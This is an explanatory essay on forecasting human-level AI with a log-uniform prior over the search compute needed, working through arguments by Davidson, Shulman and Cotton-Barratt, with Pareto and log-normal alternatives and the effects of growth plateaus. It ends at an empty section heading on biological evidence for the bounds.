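# Estimating the chance of human-level AI from a log-uniform prior over the computing power needed to find it

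## The argument and its arithmetic

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the probability that, within a given period, people will build software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. One method treats the invention as a search in which researchers try out algorithms, each trial uses computation, and the search succeeds when the computation used reaches some total. Nobody knows that total, even to within many powers of ten, so the forecaster spreads belief evenly over the powers of ten that seem possible and asks how many of them the growth of computing will cover in, say, the next ten years. If it will cover half of those that are left, the method puts the chance of human-level AI within the ten years at about a half.

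This calculation does not depend on how capable present AI systems are. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a March 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns only how much research and computation went into AI, and that nobody has yet built human-level AI. The probability this person should give to its being built in the coming years is a prior, meaning a probability held before looking at more specific evidence and revised afterwards.

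### The terms

Forecasters define human-level AI differently. Davidson adds the condition that the software must do the work for no more money than a human would cost, and he would accept a collection of narrower programs as well as a single one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (June 2024), part of Situational Awareness, that he means a system that could take over his own job or a friend's and do everything an AI researcher or engineer does, though robotics might take longer. A less demanding definition presumably takes less computation to meet, so two forecasters can use the same method and still be forecasting different events.

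Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Davidson assumes, based on a colleague's estimate, that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. Forecasters call this kind of estimate the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation needed to repeat the evolution of human intelligence, which Davidson puts at 10^41 FLOP. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, apart.

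Search compute is the computation used to find a working algorithm, including experiments and training runs (in which a program adjusts itself to data) that fail. It excludes the computation needed to run the finished program, so a program that runs on 10^15 FLOP/s could still have taken 10^32 FLOP to find. Required search compute, the unknown in the problem, is the amount at which people would first find human-level AI. Cumulative compute is the amount they have used on the search up to a given date. The lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest values that a forecaster allows for the requirement. A log-uniform prior gives the same probability to every order of magnitude between those bounds. The remaining range is the number of orders of magnitude between cumulative compute today and the upper bound.

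Davidson would ideally count all the computation used in AI research, but he mostly tracks the largest amount used for any one system, which is easier to measure and forecast. As long as the largest run uses a constant share of the total, both quantities grow by the same number of orders of magnitude in a given time, although the total is larger.

Suppose developers have spent 10^27 FLOP on the search so far and the upper bound is the evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP. The remaining range is then 14 orders of magnitude.

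### Shulman's version

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the argument in June 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Patel had pressed him on why anyone should expect AI systems to become reliable enough to speed up AI research. Shulman answered that the inputs are growing. He cited figures from Epoch, a research group, on the computation used for machine-learning systems since 1952. That computation has grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude, perhaps 24. A little over half of those orders of magnitude came between 1952 and 2010 and the rest after 2010, when growth was about four times as fast as for most of the field's history.

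Shulman used comparisons with biology to set both ends of the range of computation that human-level AI might take. For the low end, he thought one probably could not get it from the computation in a minute of a fruit fly's existence, which is how he characterised the early days of AI. He allowed that computers sometimes beat brains by an enormous margin. A calculator does arithmetic with a minute fraction of a brain's computing power, because chips are fast and reliable at long chains of steps. But he doubted that anyone would beat biology by enough to get general intelligence from a small fraction of an insect brain's computing power. The high end is the computation needed for evolution by brute force, minus some easy savings. Engineers can select for intelligence the whole time, they need not try the same fatal mutation repeatedly, and their training methods keep what a network has learned,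 whereas evolution passes on only what fits in a small amount of DNA. He thought it very implausible that the search would take more computation than this.

Between those ends, Shulman would have held what he called a "pretty uniformish prior" in the 2000s, with weight at points such as the equivalent of 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations. But in 2005 he would have lowered his credence for the next five or ten years, because he could see nothing that looked like the cusp of human-level AI.

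Shulman expected the scale-up then under way to cover, within ten years or so, about half of the orders of magnitude of computing power that remained before brute-force evolution. A log-uniform prior spreads its weight evenly over those orders of magnitude, so he felt obliged to put about half of his credence on human-level AI arriving during the scale-up, provided that people ever build it, which he thought likely. Recent progress in language models also seemed to him to support this conclusion, though that evidence is separate from the prior.

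His argument contains two claims. The first is that the present is a period of "very elevated chance of AI per year". To accept this, a forecaster only needs to spread probability roughly evenly over the nearby orders of magnitude of computing power. If developers cross them four times as fast as before, the chance per year is about four times as high, whether the range ends at 10^35 or at 10^45. The second claim is that the chance over the scale-up is about a half. To estimate this, the forecaster also needs an upper bound, and the result depends on where it is set.

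### From an even spread to a chance per decade

Owen Cotton-Barratt had worked out the mathematics nine years earlier, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He considered problems that need to be solved only once and whose difficulty people cannot guess even to an order of magnitude, such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving Goldbach's conjecture or creating a machine superintelligence. He assumed that each problem is solved once the resources spent on it reach some threshold, and that spending less achieves nothing. He acknowledged that this is a simplification, since resources are not all alike and researchers can be lucky. In this model the threshold is fixed, and probability represents only uncertainty about where it lies.

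Write x for the lower bound, y for the upper bound and z for the amount that people have spent. If belief is even over the logarithm of the difficulty, the chance that the threshold lies below z is the share of the range that z has covered:

chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

With base-ten logarithms, the numerator and denominator are both measured in orders of magnitude. Each doubling of total computing power adds the same probability anywhere in the range. If the range spans 20 orders of magnitude, each doubling adds 0.30/20, or 1.5 percentage points.

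This is the view from before the search starts. A forecaster today also knows that the search has failed so far. Cotton-Barratt's update is to cut off the part of the range that the search has already covered and to scale up the rest until it again adds to one. Let c be cumulative compute today, and let the coming period raise it to z. At the outset, the chance that the threshold lay between c and z was log(z/c)/log(y/x). The chance of reaching c without success was log(y/c)/log(y/x). Dividing the former by the latter removes log(y/x) and leaves

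chance of success in the period = log(z/c) / log(y/c) = orders of magnitude covered / remaining range

The lower bound x no longer appears in the result. Suppose that cumulative compute will grow by seven orders of magnitude in the next decade, from 10^27 to 10^34, and that the upper bound is 10^41. A forecaster who had put the lower bound at 10^21 began with 20 orders, gave these seven a 35% probability, and gave a 70% chance that the search would reach 10^27 without success. Dividing 35% by 70% gives a 50% chance of success in the next decade. A forecaster who had put the lower bound at 10^15 began with 26 orders, and the two probabilities become 27% and 54%, which again give 50%. Whether an insect's worth of computation could have been enough no longer affects the forecast, because that much has already been tried. The lower bound matters only if it is still above cumulative compute, because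 growth below it has no chance of producing AI. With a lower bound of 10^29, only five of the next seven orders would count, out of twelve in total, so the chance would be 42%.

Failure also raises the chance of success in each remaining order of magnitude. In the example, the next order has a one in fourteen chance, or 7%. If the search crosses seven orders without success, the eighth has a one in seven chance, or 14%, and the chance keeps rising until it reaches 100% for the last order before the bound. Davidson notes that his main model behaves the opposite way. It gives each small increase in computing a constant but unknown chance of success, so a long run of failures suggests that the chance is low and that the next attempt is less likely to succeed. Under a log-uniform prior with a firm upper bound, the same run of failures is a reason to expect success soon, because fewer possible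 values remain for the requirement. Which reaction is sensible depends on how much one trusts the bound. Davidson advises using a uniform distribution only if one has an end-point by which one is confident of success.

Although the chance of success per order of magnitude rises, the chance per FLOP falls over nearly the whole range, because each order of magnitude contains ten times as many FLOP as the one below. Another 10^27 FLOP today would double the total and bring a 2% chance of success. Once the total had reached 10^34, the same addition would bring almost no chance of success.

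The compute developers add in a year therefore matters only in proportion to what they have already used, so it is natural to describe growth as a multiple. If cumulative compute grows fivefold every year, it gains 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. In the example, that gives a 5.0% chance of success in the first year. If nine years pass without success, the chance in the tenth is 9.1%. Over the whole decade the total gains 6.99 orders, for a chance of 6.99/14, or 50%. If compute instead grows by one order every 6.7 years, roughly a doubling every two years, the chance is 1.1% in the first year and 11% over the decade, which covers 1.49 orders.

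The same arithmetic can account for Shulman's lower credence for the years just ahead. A forecaster who can rule out human-level AI in the next two years subtracts the 1.4 orders of magnitude that fivefold annual growth will cover in that time from both the numerator and the remaining range. That leaves 5.6 out of 12.6, or 44% for the decade, compared with 50% under the plain formula. Ruling out six years gives 29%. Some of the probability removed from the early years moves to later years of the same decade, so the ten-year figure falls by less than the probability removed.

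### Probability above the bound

The plain formula gives an implausible result when the example is extended to a second decade. If ten years of fivefold annual growth fail to produce human-level AI, cumulative compute is about 10^34 FLOP and seven orders of magnitude remain. Ten more years at the same pace would cover practically all of them, so the formula makes success by the end of the second decade nearly certain. Such confidence is hard to justify when the first decade failed completely. It comes entirely from the assumption that the search cannot pass 10^41 FLOP without success.

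The estimate can be corrected by reserving some probability, m, for the possibility that as much search as evolution did would not produce human-level AI. It might take more search than that, it might require something other than computation, or it might be impossible. In reply to a reader's comment on the Global Priorities Project post, Cotton-Barratt recommended estimating the chance that success is possible at all and multiplying by it. If m is 10% today, the example's 50% becomes 45%. Shulman stated his estimate of one half as conditional on people ever making AI, so the listener still has to multiply it by the chance that they do.

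The probability above the bound does not stay where it started, however. Picture a hundred equally likely worlds. In ten of them the requirement lies above the bound, and in the other ninety it lies somewhere in the range, evenly spread. Now let the search cover half of the range without success. Forty-five of the ninety worlds are out, because in those the search would have succeeded. The ten are all still in. Of the 55 that survive, ten are worlds with the requirement above the bound, which is 18%. In general, if the probability above the bound starts at m and the search covers a fraction f of the range in vain, it becomes

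m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − f))

and with m = 10% and f = 50% this is 0.10/0.55, the same 18%.

In the extended example, the chance of success in the second decade is about 82%, compared with near-certainty under the plain formula. If that decade fails too, the forecaster puts nearly 99% probability on the requirement being above the bound. The chance per order of magnitude still rises towards the end of the range, but less steeply. It reaches 39% for the last order, whereas it would be 100% if the prior put no probability above the bound. The prior doesn't specify how the probability above the bound is distributed.

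The more strongly the forecaster had expected success by now, the further m moves. Davidson shows this with models that count calendar years of research since 1956 and start with a 20% weight on human-level AI being impossible. If a model gives the first year of research a 1-in-300 chance of success, that weight rises only to 23% by 2020. If the first year's chance is 1 in 10, it rises to 67%.

The lower bound cancels among the possibilities inside the range, but f still depends on it if m describes a forecaster's belief before the search began. In the example, if the range starts at 10^21, the search has covered six of its 20 orders of magnitude, and an original 10% has risen to 14%. If the range starts at 10^15, the search has covered twelve of 26, and the 10% has risen to 17%. The chance for the coming decade of fivefold annual growth is 43% in the first case and 41% in the second. A forecaster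 can avoid this small difference by stating m as of today.

Davidson's log-uniform calculation, which uses figures from 2020, sets the lower bound at 10^21 FLOP, the computation a human brain performs in two weeks. He chose this bound because he thought developers would have to run any such system for about that long just to fix its faults. The upper bound is the evolution anchor, 20 orders of magnitude higher. He set aside 20% of the probability for requirements above it, which left 4% for each order. By his count, the largest training run of the time, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had already covered 2.7 orders, eliminating 10.8% of the original probability. Dividing 4% by the remaining 89.2% raises the probability for each remaining order to about 4.5%.

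To estimate the growth in computing power up to 2036, Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall by two orders of magnitude and that spending on the largest run would rise from GPT-3's $4.6 million to either $100 million (conservative) or $100 billion (aggressive). The conservative assumption gives 3.3 orders of magnitude of growth, which at 4.5% per order yields the 15% he reports. The aggressive one gives 6.3 orders and, from these rounded inputs, about 28%; he reports 29%. His other models based on computing gave 7 to 13% on the conservative assumption and 13 to 22% on the aggressive one, so the log-uniform prior gave the highest probabilities. He attributes high results of this sort to the late starting point, since a search that only became serious in about 2020 has had little opportunity to fail so far.

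### Steady growth and plateaus

Figures for the growth of computing usually describe a flow, such as the computation that developers use in a year, but the formula uses a stock, the total to date. The distinction makes little difference while growth is steady. If the yearly amounts are 1, 5, 25 and 125, the running totals are 1, 6, 31 and 156. In the fourth year the total grows by a factor of 5.03, close to the yearly amount's factor of 5, because the latest year makes up most of the total.

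If the rate of spending, r, grows continuously at an exponential rate g, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, then all past spending adds up to r/g. Because g is constant, the ratio of total to rate is also constant, and the two rise in parallel on a logarithmic scale. When spending grows fivefold each year, g is 1.61, so all past spending equals about seven and a half months of spending at today's rate.

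If the yearly use of computing power stops growing and stays level, each further year adds 1.61 times the total at the moment of levelling off. After ten years the total is 1 + 16.1, or about 17 times what it was at that moment, a gain of 1.2 orders of magnitude. After twenty years it is about 33 times what it was. The second decade adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude because developers use the same amount of computing power as in the first decade but add it to a larger total.

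The first of these figures depends on the level at which spending is held flat. The calculation uses the rate on the last day of growth, which under fivefold growth is twice the average of the last year. Holding spending at the last full year's total instead gives 0.95 orders of magnitude for the first flat decade and still about 0.3 for the second.

In the example, five years of fivefold growth followed by five flat years therefore cover 3.49 + 0.96 = 4.45 orders of magnitude. Dividing by 14 gives a probability of 32% (or 30% with the other way of counting). The table compares this path with others, all starting from 10^27 FLOP with the bound at 10^41.

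| Yearly compute over the next ten years | Orders of magnitude added to the total | Chance with nothing above the bound | Chance with 10% above the bound today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5x a year throughout | 7.0 | 50% | 45% |
| Grows 5x a year for five years, then stays flat | 4.5 | 32% | 29% |
| Slows today from 5x a year to one order per 6.7 years | 2.2 | 15% | 14% |
| Grows one order per 6.7 years, as it always has | 1.5 | 11% | 10% |
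| Stays flat from today, after 5x growth | 1.2 | 9% | 8% |

The third and fourth rows have the same growth in yearly compute over the ten years, yet they differ by more than half an order of magnitude. After a long period of slow growth, the compute already used equals nearly three years at the current rate, so new compute takes longer to exceed it. The past total is much smaller relative to the current rate after a period of fivefold growth, and new compute soon exceeds it even if growth is slow from then on. For the same reason, stopping all growth today would still leave a 9% chance for the decade, not far below the 11% from steady growth at the slow pace.

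Plateaus matter because the fast growth cannot last. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he used to think it unreasonable to concentrate the probability of human-level AI in any one decade, since that looked like the usual error of thinking one's own time special. He now thinks the uncertainty should range over orders of magnitude of computing rather than years, and that the 2020s will cover far more of those than other decades. He estimates about ten, compared with 1 to 1.5 a decade from Moore's law (the long-running doubling of what a chip can hold) at its best. After that he expects slow progress. Spending on the largest computing clusters will be near the limit of what businesses and economies can afford, and from then on it can rise only with economic growth of about 2% a year. Chip makers will have taken the one-time gains from designing chips solely for AI, and the field will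 have hired most of the available talent. Assuming growth of 2% a year instead of a flat line barely changes the arithmetic, since the first decade after the boom then adds 1.27 orders of magnitude instead of 1.23.

Aschenbrenner's ten orders of magnitude are not directly comparable with the seven in the example, because he counts effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A method that needs only a tenth of the computation for the same result adds one order of magnitude. His trend figure for the algorithmic part is half an order a year. Adding that to ten years of fivefold annual growth would raise the example from 7 orders to 12, and the chance from 50% to 86%. But the bound of 10^41 is an amount of physical computation, and the search it limits is itself a search for better algorithms. Shulman pointed out to Patel that developers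 with more computation can run more experiments and so find better methods, which means that some of the gain credited to software comes from hardware. A forecaster who adds algorithmic gains to the computation used to find them may therefore be counting the same progress twice.

The plateau shapes the forecast over time more than anything else does. On the path with five years of fivefold annual growth and then no growth, the chance of success in the first decade is 32%. If that decade passes without success, 9.5 orders of magnitude remain. The second decade covers 0.44 of them, so its chance of success is under 5%. The search would reach the middle of the 14 orders, and with it an even chance of having succeeded, after ten years of uninterrupted fivefold growth, but with the plateau this takes about two thousand years.

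## Theoretical arguments about the shape of the prior

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of prior. In the running example, developers have used 10^27 FLOP, the upper bound is 10^41, and computing power grows by seven orders of magnitude in the coming decade. The log-uniform prior then gives a 50% chance of human-level AI within the decade. A prior spread evenly over the number of FLOP would put 90% of the probability between 10^40 and 10^41, and the chance for the decade would be about 10^34/10^41, or one in ten million. A forecaster using either prior could claim to have no opinion about the requirement, so anyone who prefers the log-uniform prior needs a reason to spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude rather than over individual operations.

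### Ignorance of scale

One argument for a log-uniform prior is that a forecaster with no idea how much computation is required should hold the same belief in every unit. The requirement is the same amount whether people count it in operations, in quadrillions of operations or in years of a human brain's activity. Statisticians call such a belief scale-invariant, meaning that the requirement is as likely to lie between x and 2x as between ax and 2ax, for any multiplier a.

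Let p(x) be the probability density, meaning the probability per FLOP in the neighbourhood of x. Multiplying a narrow interval at x by a moves it to ax and makes it a times as wide. For the two intervals to have equal probability,

p(ax) · a = p(x)

Setting x to 1 gives p(a) = p(1)/a, so the density is inversely proportional to the size. At ten times the size, the density is a tenth as high but an order of magnitude contains ten times as many FLOP, so every order of magnitude gets the same probability. This is the log-uniform prior. An even spread over FLOP fails the test, because the probability of the interval at ax is then a times that of the interval at x.

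This density cannot be a probability distribution unless it has bounds. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude, and if each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. The cumulative compute already used sets the lower bound, because the search has ruled out everything below it. There is no natural upper bound, and the forecast depends heavily on the one chosen. If the upper bound in the example moves from 10^41 to 10^55, the chance for the decade falls from 50% to 25%. At 10^97 it is 10%, and it approaches zero as the bound rises further, so a forecaster with no idea of the scale could not get a forecast from this prior.

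The method's estimate therefore depends on some knowledge of scale, which weakens the argument from units. Forecasters know roughly how much computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and they may have reasons to think the requirement is near that amount. Scale invariance explains why someone who knows only the two bounds should treat each power of ten between them as equally likely, but it does not show that forecasters know so little.

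### Wide and smooth beliefs

In his 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt assumed something weaker than complete ignorance. He thought that people have too many small pieces of evidence about a problem to write down their exact belief, and asked what properties that belief would probably have. He counted a forecaster as deeply uncertain if, for every amount X, they put at most 30% probability on the difficulty lying between X and 10X, though the 30% threshold is adjustable.

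Cotton-Barratt then pictured such a belief as a curve over the orders of magnitude. Uncertainty smooths the curve, and it probably has a single peak unless the forecaster has several distinct ideas of how people will do the task. It cannot be narrow, since the forecaster does not know even the order of magnitude. A wide, smooth curve is nearly level over a short stretch, so one can treat that stretch as log-uniform. He connected this with Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers about 30% begin with the digit 1. A log-uniform distribution gives the same figure, because the numbers from 1 to 2 take up 0.30 of an order of magnitude.

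A bell curve over orders of magnitude passes the 30% test with a standard deviation of just 1.3 orders, and such a curve stays within a factor of two of its peak for only about three orders. The example requires a level stretch of seven orders for the decade and fourteen for the whole remaining range. To stay within a factor of two of its peak that long, a bell curve would need a standard deviation of about three orders for the decade and about six for the whole range. The test alone therefore supports the claim that the next order of magnitude is about as likely to succeed as the one after it, but it is too weak to support a 50% chance for half of the range.

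Cotton-Barratt approximated the curve with a box, or a log-uniform prior between two bounds. In his illustration, the box is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He called the approximation crude but easy and described two kinds of problem for which it might fail.

In the first kind, part of the task takes a known amount of resources. If a project combines something of unknown difficulty with routine work that takes 1,000 units of resources, the total must exceed 1,000, and much of the probability may lie just above that. Human-level AI may also include routine work, such as the two weeks of running that set Davidson's lower bound, but developers have already used far more computation than that work requires.

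The other kind has a slow method that is sure to work with a known amount of computing power, say 100,000 units, and perhaps a quicker one that nobody has found. Probability is spread below 100,000 units, with a spike at 100,000 for the possibility that no quicker method exists. This case matters a great deal here because people who use the evolution anchor as an upper bound treat evolution as a slow method that would work.

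Suppose that, before considering evolution, a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the 28 orders of magnitude from 10^27 to 10^55 FLOP for the computing power needed by the best other method. The decade covers 7 of them, so its chance is 25%. The forecaster then learns that rerunning evolution would work with 10^41 FLOP. Evolution would need less computing power than the other method in half of cases, so the half of the probability above 10^41 moves to 10^41. The half below stays at 3.6% per order of magnitude, and the chance for the decade is still 25%. The plain formula instead discards everything above 10^41 and doubles the rest, which gives 50%. Doubling is correct only if the computing power needed to rerun evolution is also evidence about how much other methods need.

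### The Pareto model

A prior can do without an upper bound if its density falls slightly faster than 1/x. The argument from units permits this in a weaker form. If a change of unit must preserve only the relative probabilities of different intervals, the density can be any power of x. Cotton-Barratt started from such a scale-free prior, updated it on the resources spent without success, and arrived at a Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that the total grows from c to z without success is

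(c/z)^α

where α, the shape parameter, sets how quickly the chance of continued failure shrinks. The log-uniform density is the limiting case in which α is zero.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed the Pareto form for forecasts of artificial general intelligence and applied it to calendar time. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper* (2013), they forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress is needed, which comes before the arrival of AI.

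One justification given for the Pareto form is dimensional analysis. If the only relevant duration anyone knows is how long the search has lasted so far, the chance that it lasts until some later date can depend only on the ratio of its total length by then to its length now. If g(a) is the chance that the search is still unsuccessful when it has lasted a times as long as now, then g(6) = g(2) · g(3), because to last six times as long it must first double in length and then triple. The smooth functions that multiply in this way are powers, and g(a) = a^−α is the Pareto form. The same reasoning works for computation, with cumulative compute in place of elapsed time.

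Fallenstein and Mennen also appealed to stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent draws from them are added together. All of these except the normal distribution have power-law tails, like the Pareto distribution. They are relevant to AI if its total difficulty is the sum of many separate difficulties, a few of which may be enormous. Cotton-Barratt made the related point that a single sub-question can contain nearly all of a research question's difficulty, so solving the others may help little.

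Their remaining justification was Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial from the record of past trials. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also starts from this rule. Under the rule, as in Davidson's main model, a long run of failures leads the forecaster to expect a longer wait. This is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) showed that a constant risk of ending is enough to produce the effect if the size of the risk is uncertain, and that the effect can arise even when the risk increases with age, although people often think the risk must decline.

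The shape parameter matters as much to the Pareto model as the upper bound does to the log-uniform one. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Fallenstein and Mennen estimated that the field was about 60 years old and from this got a median of about 60 more years, depending on the exact distribution. A Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives this median, since the chance of lasting twice as long is one half. It gives human-level AI a 14% chance of arriving in the first ten years, 33% in the first thirty, and 20% between 40 and 90 years ahead. An AI-generated abstract of Fallenstein and Mennen also has 20% for that later period, but only 13% for the first thirty years. No Pareto distribution can produce both figures, because its chance per year always declines, and 13% in the first thirty years would leave less than 18% for the later period.

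According to MIRI, the paper concluded that a Pareto distribution calls for more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a normal one. The log-uniform prior has a similar implication because it too gives the very next increase in computing power some chance of success.

But a value of α that is plausible for years can be absurd for FLOP. With α = 1, a tenfold increase in cumulative compute gives a 90% chance of success, and the seven orders of magnitude in the example make success almost certain. Cotton-Barratt saw no way to derive α from first principles, and suggested estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. When a reader asked whether any set of solved problems follows a Pareto distribution, he did not name one, and referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen's justifications.

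He also showed that, at any one moment, the log-uniform prior behaves like a Pareto distribution. After z units of resources have failed, the chance of success from one more unit is α/z under the Pareto distribution and 1/(z · ln(y/z)) under the log-uniform prior with upper bound y, so the two match when α equals 1/ln(y/z). In the example, α is 1/ln(10^14), or about 0.031. Cotton-Barratt thought people could estimate the width of a box more sensibly than a shape parameter. The example supports this, because few people have an opinion on whether α is 0.03 or 0.06, even though those values correspond to about 14 and seven remaining orders of magnitude.

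### Priors with the same median

A forecaster might also believe that the computing power needed is the product of many uncertain factors, such as the computing power used per experiment, the number of experiments and the share of them that produce useful results. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The forecaster's prior would then be roughly log-normal, which means a bell curve over orders of magnitude.

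The table compares the log-uniform, Pareto and log-normal priors, which all start from 10^27 FLOP and have a median of 10^34. The log-uniform prior ends at 10^41, and the Pareto distribution has α = 0.043. The log-normal has a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude before the part below 10^27 is removed. Each row gives the chance that the search succeeds within the next order of magnitude if it has failed up to that point.

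| Cumulative compute so far | Log-uniform | Pareto | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 7% | 9% | 3% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 10^34 FLOP | 14% | 9% | 20% |
| 10^37 FLOP | 25% | 9% | 31% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 100% | 9% | 41% |

The chance rises under the log-uniform prior because fewer orders of magnitude remain. Under the Pareto distribution it stays the same, since a tenfold increase always multiplies the chance of continued failure by the same factor. Under the log-normal it starts lowest, because most of the probability lies far above today's total, and rises quickly as the search approaches the median. Today the Pareto distribution puts 25% of its probability above 10^41, the log-normal about 4%, and the log-uniform prior none.

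All three priors have the same median, so each gives a 50% chance for a decade that covers seven orders of magnitude, but their estimates differ if growth slows. On the earlier path with a plateau after five years, the chance is 32% under the log-uniform prior, 36% under the Pareto distribution and 25% under the log-normal. If growth falls back to its old pace today, the figures are 15%, 19% and 8%.

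The median matters most for the log-normal. Under this prior, the next order of magnitude has an 11% chance of success if the median is 10^30 instead of about 10^34, and a chance below 0.1% if the median is 10^40. A log-uniform prior with a median of 10^40 would still give 4%. A forecaster who chooses a log-normal therefore needs to know where to put the median, and people choose a log-uniform prior mainly because they do not know this.

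### Whether the cost of one method is evidence about another

The slow-method case left open whether the computation evolution used is evidence of how much other ways to build AI would need. Readers argued about this in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. The reply defends a forecast, based on the computation that brains and evolution have used, against criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

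One commenter endorsed the general rule that if 10^23 FLOP would not be enough to achieve something and 10^43 would, a fair first guess is that 10^33 has a 50% chance of being enough. The range spans 20 orders of magnitude, so there would be a 20% chance that the required amount falls within the first four above 10^23. The commenter thought this was reasonable based on the range alone, but that a final estimate should also take other considerations into account.

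A critic found the rule surprising. Rerunning evolution by brute force would be hopeless with only four more orders of magnitude of computing power. Scaled-up neural networks might succeed at that point, but they might also stop improving and never reach human level. The critic saw no reason for the computing power they need to stay below a limit that comes from an unrelated algorithm. The critic also argued that engineers often cut the computing power a method needs by a factor of ten, but almost never by a factor of 10^10. Reductions that large come from a different kind of algorithm, whose requirements are hard to predict from those of the old one.

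The defender replied that the rule was about the best method of any kind, so the weakness of a shortened evolution was irrelevant. A slow algorithm shows that a problem is solvable. In the fields of computer science the defender knew best, such as graph problems, reducing 10^40 steps to 10^30 seemed routine, and one algorithm's running time often helped predict that of a very different one. The defender thought the same was true of machine learning but had much less data there.

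Simple examples support either view. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 10^20 takes about 10^20 steps, but a schoolbook formula gives the answer in three. Finding the shortest round trip through 25 cities by brute force means comparing about 3 × 10^23 routes. A standard method that stores partial results needs roughly 2 × 10^10 steps, which is not far from the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Neither example shows what is typical. That would require a large sample of problems, with the number of steps needed by the first known method and by the best later one, which the commenters did not have.

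This disagreement affects the forecast. In the earlier calculation, the chance of human-level AI within the decade was 50% if the computing power used by evolution is fully informative about other methods, and 25% if it is not informative at all. Giving the two positions equal weight results in a chance of about 38%.

The critic also asked what would change if evolution had taken 10^60 FLOP. The defender answered that doubling the range from 20 to 40 orders of magnitude would halve the probability of a typical order of magnitude, from 5% to 2.5%. That is right if the prior is log-uniform up to the amount of computation evolution used, but it assumes the connection between that amount and the prior, which the critic disputed.

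Another argument for a connection used a smaller gap. Suppose governments banned any AI experiment using more than ten times the computing power of the biggest so far, and someone then proved that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. We should then expect human-level AI sooner, even though nobody would be allowed to use that much, because the proof makes it more likely that ten times would be enough, perhaps after some years of further research. The critic accepted this for a gap of a factor of ten but denied that it extends to ten or twenty orders of magnitude. The example shows that an upper bound can be informative about amounts below it, but how far below depends on how often research greatly reduces the computing power needed.

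The defender made an exception to the rule for bounds whose exponents differ by many orders of magnitude, where it seems more natural to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. If the bounds were 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), the log-uniform midpoint would be about 2^(2^99), but the defender would rather guess something near 2^(2^50). For AI this makes little difference, because the exponent only rises from 27 to 41 between 10^27 and 10^41. An even spread over the exponent's logarithm gives the decade a 55% chance instead of 50%. That spread is also not scale-invariant, so the result depends on the units. In units of 10^15 FLOP, the exponents run from 12 to 26 and the same procedure gives 59%.

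### Adding up separate methods

In another online discussion, a forecaster spread the probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor, so each order of magnitude got almost 6%. This was about four times the probability of the lifetime anchor in the forecast Karnofsky defended. The forecaster acknowledged that perhaps only 90 or 95% of the probability should be spread over this range, to leave room for a requirement above the evolution anchor.

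A sceptic objected that the probability distribution for brute-force evolution should be a bell curve centred on the computing power it is estimated to need. Rerunning evolution with only 10 to 100 simulated creatures has a chance of success much closer to zero than to 4%, so the lower orders of magnitude should get probability only from other methods. The forecaster agreed, and said that ideally one would list every method, draw a bell curve for each and add them up, with the log-uniform prior as a first approximation to that total. The forecaster still preferred the log-uniform prior because a list of methods may be incomplete, which makes the total unreliable.

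A small calculation supports this reply. Suppose five methods are equally likely to reach human-level AI first, and the computing power each needs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If the curves are centred on 10^28, 10^31, 10^34, 10^37 and 10^40 FLOP, the combined distribution gives each order of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^38 a probability of 6% to 7%, so it is nearly flat there even though each curve has a peak. A forecaster who had never thought of the methods at 10^31 and 10^34, and gave the other three a third each, would assign only about 1% to the range from 10^32 to 10^33. An even spread protects against such gaps by assuming that unknown methods fill them.

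Updating on past failure is also more complicated when there are several methods. The plain formula rules out every requirement below cumulative compute, as if each failed experiment counted equally against all methods. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a search without this assumption. A researcher thinks up approaches without knowing which are good, and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Good approaches succeed at a rate that depends on the problem's unknown difficulty, so a failure can mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones.

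Wu's model is about how to search and does not favour any particular prior over difficulty, though it suggests that the total computation used in the search is an incomplete record of what researchers have tried. If developers have used 10^27 FLOP on one family of methods and 10^22 on another, the failures so far rule out much less for the neglected family. The plain formula gives another 10^27 FLOP a 2% chance of success, but using that computation on the neglected family would cover five orders of magnitude that are untried for those methods.

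## Biological evidence for the bounds

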